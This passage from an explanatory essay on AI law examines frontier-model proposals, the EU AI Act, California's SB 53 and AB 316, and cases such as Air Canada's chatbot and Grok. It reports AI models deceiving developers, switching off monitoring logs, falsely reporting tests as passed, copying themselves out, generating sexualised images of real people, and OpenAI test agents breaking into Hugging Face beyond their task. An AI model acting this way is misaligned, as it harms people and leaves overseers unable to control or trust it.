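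On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of development to progress on safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the plan, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The authorities could block a model's training as well as its use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

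Amodei's plan binds the companies that build the most advanced models, including when they train and use them internally. It restricts what companies build and deploy, even in the case of self-improvement. The Beijing scientists said that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval, whereas Amodei would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

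Under Amodei's proposal, companies that met the new requirements would still be liable in tort, the law of compensation for harm, and states could pass stricter rules than the federal ones. His critics should want this, but they doubt that Anthropic will fight for it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), said the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Tort liability would not meet that objection, because they are concerned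 about a catastrophe after which it may be too late to sue.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

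Perplexity avoids the thirty-million-trials problem because it measures something the model does with every word, not a rare event. But it measures ability rather than conduct, so two models with the same score could break into computers at very different rates.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Read alone, the phrase supports the critics' complaint, since no system becomes a superintelligence unless a company trains it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the post's other principle would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, which is close to Russell's proposal.

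OpenAI's proposed limits forbid building beyond a certain point and bind only the developers who agree to them. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September and President Trump described as "morally binding". The engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) supports limits in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, but points out that voluntary ones "reward whoever ignores them". Under Russell's proposal, a company that ignored the rules could not legally sell its model.

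Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Casar described the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". The permanent ban would apply to building such a system, however it behaves, so it would bind whoever tried to build one. Because the ban would not depend on a safety test, a company could not use a passed test to avoid responsibility.

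Regulators would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. Someone would have to judge, perhaps before training had finished, whether a model would surpass human abilities. Westover and Sheffield's doubts about predicting a model's dangers apply to that judgement too. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development and could veto the bill.

Russell wants a conditional ban rather than a permanent one. He told Handelsblatt that he and the other signatories of a letter demanding a halt to AGI meant that nobody should build it until scientists are convinced they know how to make it safe and the public broadly accepts it. His rule would let a developer release such a system if it eventually proved it safe, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would not, however good the developer's evidence.

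## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Neither Russell's rule nor the Sanders and Casar bill is law, so the critics' claim that rules worded around machines leave firms and states with weaker legal duties needs testing against statutes already in force. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU Act bans certain practices by companies and public bodies. SB 53 describes the conduct of machines at some length, but uses the descriptions to determine when a company must publish or report something. Neither contains a plain rule that "AI systems must not" behave in some way.

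### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act opens its list of banned practices with "The following AI practices shall be prohibited", without saying who must obey. The nouns that follow imply who must. In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the first ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain manipulative systems. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the first two phrases have specific legal meanings. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, and putting it into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own system. Software can't put itself on sale, so the rule can only be addressed to people, companies and public bodies.

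Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. Article 5 binds both equally, according to *Chapter II*, a guide on an unofficial website about the Act. One of the article's bans covers systems that infer workers' emotions. If a software firm sells a call centre a camera system that scores how cheerful its staff look, both have broken the law, and neither can defend itself by saying the other was responsible.

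The ban on manipulation comes closest to a red line on behaviour, because it describes what the AI system itself does. It applies to a system that "deploys" subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. It isn't clear whose purpose the drafters meant. A company could argue that nobody there wanted its chatbot to manipulate anyone, and that a chatbot has no purposes, so no purposeful manipulation took place. That argument would rely on the critics' own view that software intends nothing.

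The EU's legislators closed most of that gap. The ban applies whether the techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour or merely have that effect, provided that the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the Act's recitals, which guide courts in reading it, the company need not have intended the harm. The recitals make some allowance for causes outside the AI system that the company could not control. On a plain reading, this allowance does not support the autonomy defence, because a chatbot's behaviour is not a cause outside the system.

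A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €1.4 billion. Small firms face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €2.8 million. Some of the bans mainly concern governments or the police, as WilmerHale notes, but each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. In some countries, a city council might therefore pay nothing for breaking a ban that a supermarket would be fined for breaking.

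### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

Article 5 does not ban self-replication, hacking or escape from human control. The Act addresses those dangers in its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

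These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or seeks power.

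The Code describes machines in terms the critics would dislike at least as much as the Beijing statement's. Under "propensities" it lists a model's tendency to collude with other models, to resist changes to its goals, and to show "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. But the companies that sign the Code make the commitments, and they have to check their models for a propensity to collude as an aircraft maker has to check for metal fatigue.

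Under the Code, a provider worried that its next model might copy itself to outside computers must work out how that could happen, test the model for the ability and the tendency, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must compare the result with risk levels it defined in advance, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If the model later copies out its own parameters without authorization, the company has five days from learning of it to make a first report. The signatories also promise to assign responsibility for these risks to particular people at every level of the company. This promise is the closest any of these texts comes to Chowdhury's demand that companies stop shifting blame to their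 products.

The Code is still much weaker than Russell's proposal. The company chooses the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and the AI Office receives the report but need not approve it before the model goes on sale. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's duties still bind both companies, though a company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it complies.

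The Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This leaves some room for Matthias's responsibility gap, because a provider might owe no fine if its model did something that no competent evaluation would have revealed. The Commission could still make the provider restrict the model or take it off the market.

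### What SB 53 says about machines

California's legislators wrote more freely about machines as actors. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The first is giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

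The comparison with human crime works against companies, although it resembles the anthropomorphism that critics warn about. Murder and theft require a guilty mind, which the law does not recognise in software. If the legislature had simply written "theft", a developer whose model emptied two billion dollars out of bank accounts could have said that no theft took place, since nobody meant to steal. The legislature instead asked what the conduct would be if a person had done it, so the definition covers the event without requiring a decision about whether the machine intended anything.

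The clause on deception gives the critics a stronger argument. One of the "critical safety incidents" that a company must report is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This wording presents the developer as the target of its own product, which is roughly what Khlaaf accused OpenAI of doing. But the supposed victim must report the incident, as is common in law. A company that loses its customers' records to hackers is a victim too, and it still has to notify the customers.

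Deception is also the only one of the four kinds of critical incident that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server without injuring anyone would therefore be reportable only if it deceived its developer in the process or caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Even deception is exempt if it happened in a test designed to provoke it, or if it didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act's list for whistleblowers is broader and includes theft of parameters that leads to property damage.

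### The duties in SB 53

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. About every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use.

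Other duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The developer must publish a short report with each new model that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who go to the authorities.

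Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is using an unreleased model to write code, and the model switches off the logging that engineers use to monitor it. If this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company has 15 days to tell the state. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Continuing to use the model violates SB 53 only if the company promised in its framework to stop using any model that tampers with monitoring, and that violation carries a separate penalty.

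SB 53 makes companies write rules for themselves and punishes them for breaking those rules or hiding what happened. It doesn't forbid a model from evading control or a company from building one that does. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These limits come from the legislature's choice to regulate disclosure. It could have used the same descriptions of machine conduct to ban the release of such models.

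Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty for violations from $10 million to $1 million and meant that risk assessments of internally used models would no longer be public, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not require them. The passages about machines evading control stayed in while these provisions were removed, which suggests that the bill's description of AI had little to do with the lighter burden on companies.

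SB 53 also doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other statutes, so a company can't present its published framework as a substitute for compensating people it has harmed. A separate California law, AB 316, determines whether the company could blame the model in a lawsuit over that harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including the definitions. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, both describe models that evade control, deceive their developers or do what would be a crime for a human, and both place the duties on the companies that train the models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws, which differ mainly on deadlines, audits and money.

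| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

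Illinois goes furthest in making people accountable for AI. Its auditors must assess whether the company has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority to do the job, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The audit only checks whether a company did what the act requires, including following its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. New York makes large developers file the names of their major owners and three contact people with its Department of Financial Services. The state's legislators had wanted penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments reduced them.

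New York's act contains the best textual evidence for the critics' legal claim. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical incident. "Person" would cover a hacker and "entity" a careless customer, and a lawyer could argue that "factor" covers the model acting on its own. The clause only preserves that argument, which a court could reject. Nor does the clause affect the duty to report or the fine for failing to, because those depend on what the company knew and did afterwards. But if a victim sued, a developer could point to the clause as a sign that the legislature had left the autonomy defence open.

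Another proposal in Illinois would do far more to free companies from responsibility. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that met the publication requirement would not be liable for mere carelessness. The bill grants this immunity to companies, and it would work just as well if "the company's software product" replaced every mention of AI.

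### Where the critics have a case

Brookings criticises statutes in which tools "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". It argues that referring to a decision by AI obscures the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it. It wants legislators to specify who determines a system's purpose, who sets the thresholds and who decides whether its output counts. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a statute might refer to a particular contractor using a face-matching program trained by a particular developer, with defined error limits.

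That would be better drafting for a contract or a procurement rule. For a general statute, the loose verb can be useful. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that make consequential decisions, or are a substantial factor in making them, and placed duties of reasonable care on developers and deployers. If it had covered only decisions by people, a lender that rejected applicants automatically could have claimed that nobody there had decided anything. As with the crime clause in SB 53, treating the machine as if it acted can stop a company from escaping responsibility through automation.

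On implementation, Brookings argues more convincingly that verbs for human behaviour don't specify for regulators what a system is supposed to do or how it might fail. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "evading", so if a model reports that a test passed when the test never ran, the developer will be the first to decide whether this was deception or a bug. It has reasons to prefer "bug", and its 15 days to report an incident start only when it discovers the incident. New York and Illinois reduced this problem by starting the reporting period once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A measurable definition of deception, such as any false entry that a model makes in a log its developer uses for monitoring, would reduce it further.

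SB 53's thresholds exempt many companies from its penalties or from all its duties. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to report a critical incident but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. A company whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act, and neither does a hospital or bank that only uses someone else's model. These limits are deliberate. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

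SB 53's fines are small even for the large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in that class, and a company that takes in $20 billion a year earns that much in about 26 minutes. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the same company would risk a fine of up to $600 million. California's penalty applies to each violation, but a company of that size would need to commit a great many violations for the total to matter. The penalty is for failing to publish, to report or to keep promises, so a developer whose model killed 60 people would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and told the state on time, though the families could still sue.

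States have exempted themselves more thoroughly than they have exempted companies. The EU's Act doesn't apply to systems that anyone, including a private contractor, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, an intelligence service could therefore use a manipulative system that a retailer could not. The exemption ends when someone uses the same system for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU legislators had limited room to regulate these uses, but no member state has to regulate them instead.

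The American laws have similar gaps. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York's act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental organisation, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* used the same definition in its engrossed text, before final passage. Under either definition, the Pentagon would not count as a developer if it trained a frontier model itself.

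The critics are right that states mostly escape these laws. Their explanation fits less well, because the EU's exclusion covers bans that are already worded as rules about what people and institutions do. Rewriting "AI systems must not" as "no one may" would not have bound any army. To do that, legislators would have to delete the exclusion or write a separate law for the armed forces, and governments have shown little interest in either.

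### Enforcement so far

The EU's bans became enforceable in August 2025, six months after they took effect. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described enforcement power as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country sometimes responsible for different bans. Two new prohibitions, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, apply from December 2026 and bring the total to ten, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The Commission, which supervises general-purpose models itself, has had the power to fine their providers only since August 2026.

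In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied. Neither side blamed the model. The difficulty was that OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking and could also offer the most authoritative reading of it.

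The intrusions by AI agents that summer put more pressure on the duty to report incidents. But the public may not learn much from the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary, so Californians may read that a model deceived its developer without learning which company made it.

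## Blaming the chatbot: Air Canada, Grok and California's AB 316

SB 53 leaves compensation to ordinary lawsuits, where a company has the most to gain from arguing that its software acted alone. The best-known example of this argument comes from a dispute over an Air Canada ticket.

### The airline and the refund

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to Toronto when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could travel first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot also gave him a link to a page on the same site that contradicted this advice, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Moffatt paid the normal price, and Air Canada refused him a refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline's representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading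 words", but pointed out that it had provided the link. Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and asked for $880.

Air Canada argued that the customer hadn't followed the proper procedure and could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the airline also argued that it wasn't liable for misinformation from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission.

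Air Canada's argument was broader and stranger than the claim that its chatbot was a person, which is how Rivers read it and how people often retell the case. The argument would also have covered a clerk on the telephone. If it had worked, the airline would have escaped liability without anyone believing that the chatbot had a mind. Treating the chatbot as a person might not have helped the airline either, since employers are generally liable for careless statements that their staff make at work.

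Rivers ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given him wrong information, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as $650.88, essentially the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare.

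The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes it as an incremental development, since earlier law had dealt with pre-programmed tools. Proof was also unusually easy because Moffatt had a screenshot and the airline's website contradicted its chatbot. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but Rivers could find a lack of care without knowing this.

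### Grok's apology

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers requests in public on Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

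Around New Year, Grok's account posted a message that began "I deeply regret an incident", described an image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. A user had asked the chatbot for an apology, and xAI had not posted one itself, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. Many headlines left out this context. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* is typical, though the article itself mentions the user's request. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Deutsche Welle, 2026) quoted the chatbot as if it were a company spokesperson: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them."

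Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) accused Reuters, Newsweek, the Daily Beast and CNBC of the same mistake, and objected that Grok only produces plausible text on request. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, showed that the apology meant little, since within a day of it the same account had told people upset by the images to "log off" in a message signed "Unapologetically, Grok". He attributed this to language models' tendency to produce whatever answer the user wants, and argued that treating Grok as its own spokesperson lets xAI avoid responsibility.

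This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the red-line texts, at least on public accountability. A company whose product has made sexual images of children owes the public an explanation. For several days many readers got generated text instead, including assurances that nobody at xAI is known to have given. When Reuters asked the company for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. xAI might have been just as silent if every headline had named it, but reporters who thought they already had a statement had less reason to keep asking for one.

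The effect did not last long, and regulators ignored the apology. By 6 January governments around the world had reacted with anger, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. That month Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI, which had bought X the year before. The British and European investigations used laws on online platforms, so they pursued the company that ran the service, while California pursued the company that built the model. On 14 January the company announced in its own name that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

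Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is a more promising defence than blaming the chatbot, because the users did ask for the images.

A victim who sued would learn nothing from the apology about what anyone at xAI had known. The Present Age cites more useful evidence from a Business Insider report published the previous September. In it, twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly came across sexual material involving child abuse while working on Grok. If managers heard about this, they would find it hard to say that the December images surprised them.

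### Electronic persons

Nine years earlier, the European Parliament had considered whether a machine could be legally responsible for harm. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the Commission to draft legislation, listed six options for the Commission to study, including giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament reasoned, much as Matthias had, that robots are harder to see as tools in someone's hands as they become more autonomous, and that when a robot makes its own decisions, the traditional rules may not identify anyone who has to pay.

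In the same resolution, though, the Parliament said that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Sparrow had argued nearly the reverse, that people are less responsible as the machine decides more. The Parliament also held that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which is that a robot may not injure a human being, must be read as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots. Proponents of red lines now give the same reply to their critics.

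Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood. More than 150 experts signed it. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said it came from a view of robots distorted by science fiction (Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, 2018). They also argued that it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility (MIT Technology Review, *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights*, 2018). Mady Delvaux, the member of parliament behind the resolution, answered that she had wanted to start a discussion about liability and had never called personhood the best solution (Maastricht University, *The timeline of e-personhood*, 2019).

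The experts' fear was reasonable because a robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If a manufacturer set up a robot as an electronic person with €50,000 and the robot did €2 million of damage, the victim would lose €1.95 million unless the manufacturer was also liable. Companies can already do something similar by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. Another of the Parliament's six options would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. That would have protected companies in much the same way without treating robots as persons, but it attracted far less anger.

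The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### What AB 316 forbids

California's legislators dealt with the problem by forbidding defendants to blame the machine. AB 316 passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office explained the law's purpose by referring to cases where AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". Critics of anthropomorphism would object to "coaxed", yet Krell's office used it to promote a law that stops companies from blaming their software.

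The law, now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that the plaintiff says caused the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as first introduced, covered only those who developed or used the AI. Adding "modified" brings in someone like the student who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Under AB 316, such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and the argument is no defence. A jury should therefore never hear it, which matters if people blame drivers and other users less once a story includes an AI. The legislature did not have to decide whether AI systems are autonomous, so Khlaaf, who denies that they are, and a researcher who is sure that they are could both support the rule.

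The law still lets a defendant raise any other defence, including evidence about causation (whether the AI's output led to the injury) and foreseeability (whether a careful person could have expected this kind of harm). A defendant can also present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that "any other person or entity" was partly to blame, but software is legally neither. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, also leaves room for blaming a "factor".

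AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. It applies to civil claims, so it doesn't change the criminal law on computer intrusion. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

### A claim under AB 316

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a chatbot on its website, using a model it licenses from a developer. A customer, Ana, asks how to get limescale off her bathroom floor, and the chatbot tells her to pour bleach over an acidic descaler. She does, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. She spends two nights in hospital, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $40,000.

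She sues the chain for negligence. Under a rule much older than AB 316, which the California Legislature summarised in its analysis of the bill, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Ana has to prove that the chain did not take ordinary care with its chatbot, that this caused her injury, and how much she lost. The chain cannot argue that the model came up with the advice by itself. It can show that it tested the chatbot on 5,000 cleaning questions before launch and got no dangerous answers, that the developer replaced the model without warning a week before the accident, and that the label on the bleach bottle told customers not to mix it with acid.

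If the jurors decide that 5,000 clean tests amounted to ordinary care, Ana gets nothing from the chain, even though nobody disputes what its chatbot told her. If they decide that the chain was careless, they might assign 50 percent of the fault to the chain, 30 percent to the developer, 20 percent to Ana for ignoring the label, and none to the chatbot. Ana's award would then fall to $32,000. Because her losses are all bills and wages, California law lets her collect the whole sum from the chain even if the developer is bankrupt. Jurors can still blame the victim after a court has ruled out blaming the machine, as some of the mock jurors did.

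To show that the chain was careless, Ana needs its test records, any earlier complaints and probably an expert to explain what a careful retailer would have done. American courts let her demand the documents, but the expert could cost more than she stands to win. Moffatt had an easier task because the airline's own web page showed that its chatbot was wrong.

The most difficult question under AB 316 will be how to separate the forbidden defence from the permitted one. A company may not argue that the AI acted alone, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and a good lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and dangerous advice from chatbots is a familiar problem, so Ana need not show that the chain could have predicted those exact words. A plaintiff hurt by behaviour that nobody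 had seen before would be in a much weaker position, close to the one Matthias described with his Mars vehicle.

Rejecting the autonomy defence has therefore been fairly easy. Rivers did it without any special statute, and nobody in the Assembly voted against AB 316. Proving what a company knew or should have known is difficult, and AB 316 does not help plaintiffs do so.

### Liability without fault in the EU

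The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) removes the need to prove carelessness. It defines software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems, even those that customers use only over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

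The recitals come close to answering Matthias directly on autonomy. A manufacturer that builds a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for any resulting harm. Ordinarily, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes that defence for software, including updates, that is still within the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers also can't use their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, which deals with one of the barriers Nissenbaum described in 1996. If a hacker contributed to the damage, the victim can still recover the full amount from the manufacturer.

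The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

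Ana's case would still be uncertain in Europe. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The shop's lawyers would compare the chatbot to the newspaper. Ana's lawyers would answer that the chatbot is software, which the directive covers, and that the advice was a malfunction.

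One defence still leaves a responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is no excuse if somebody else could have found the problem. The makers of language models could hardly use this defence for false statements, which the models are known to produce, but it might work for some new kind of behaviour. Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product.

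Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can make an old AI system count as a new product.

Moffatt could not have used the directive, because it excludes purely financial losses. Most of the people whose photographs Grok altered could not use it either, because a breach of privacy is not enough without something like a medically recognised psychological injury. They would have to rely on other laws, many of which require proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

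## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack anything outside the test. This differed from the cases of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer bad advice, and Grok, which altered photographs because users asked it to. Critics of red lines had to explain how something they regard as a mere product came to break into Hugging Face, while people who describe AI systems as agents had to show that the description would not excuse the company.

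Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one about its own systems and staff. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

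### What the agents did

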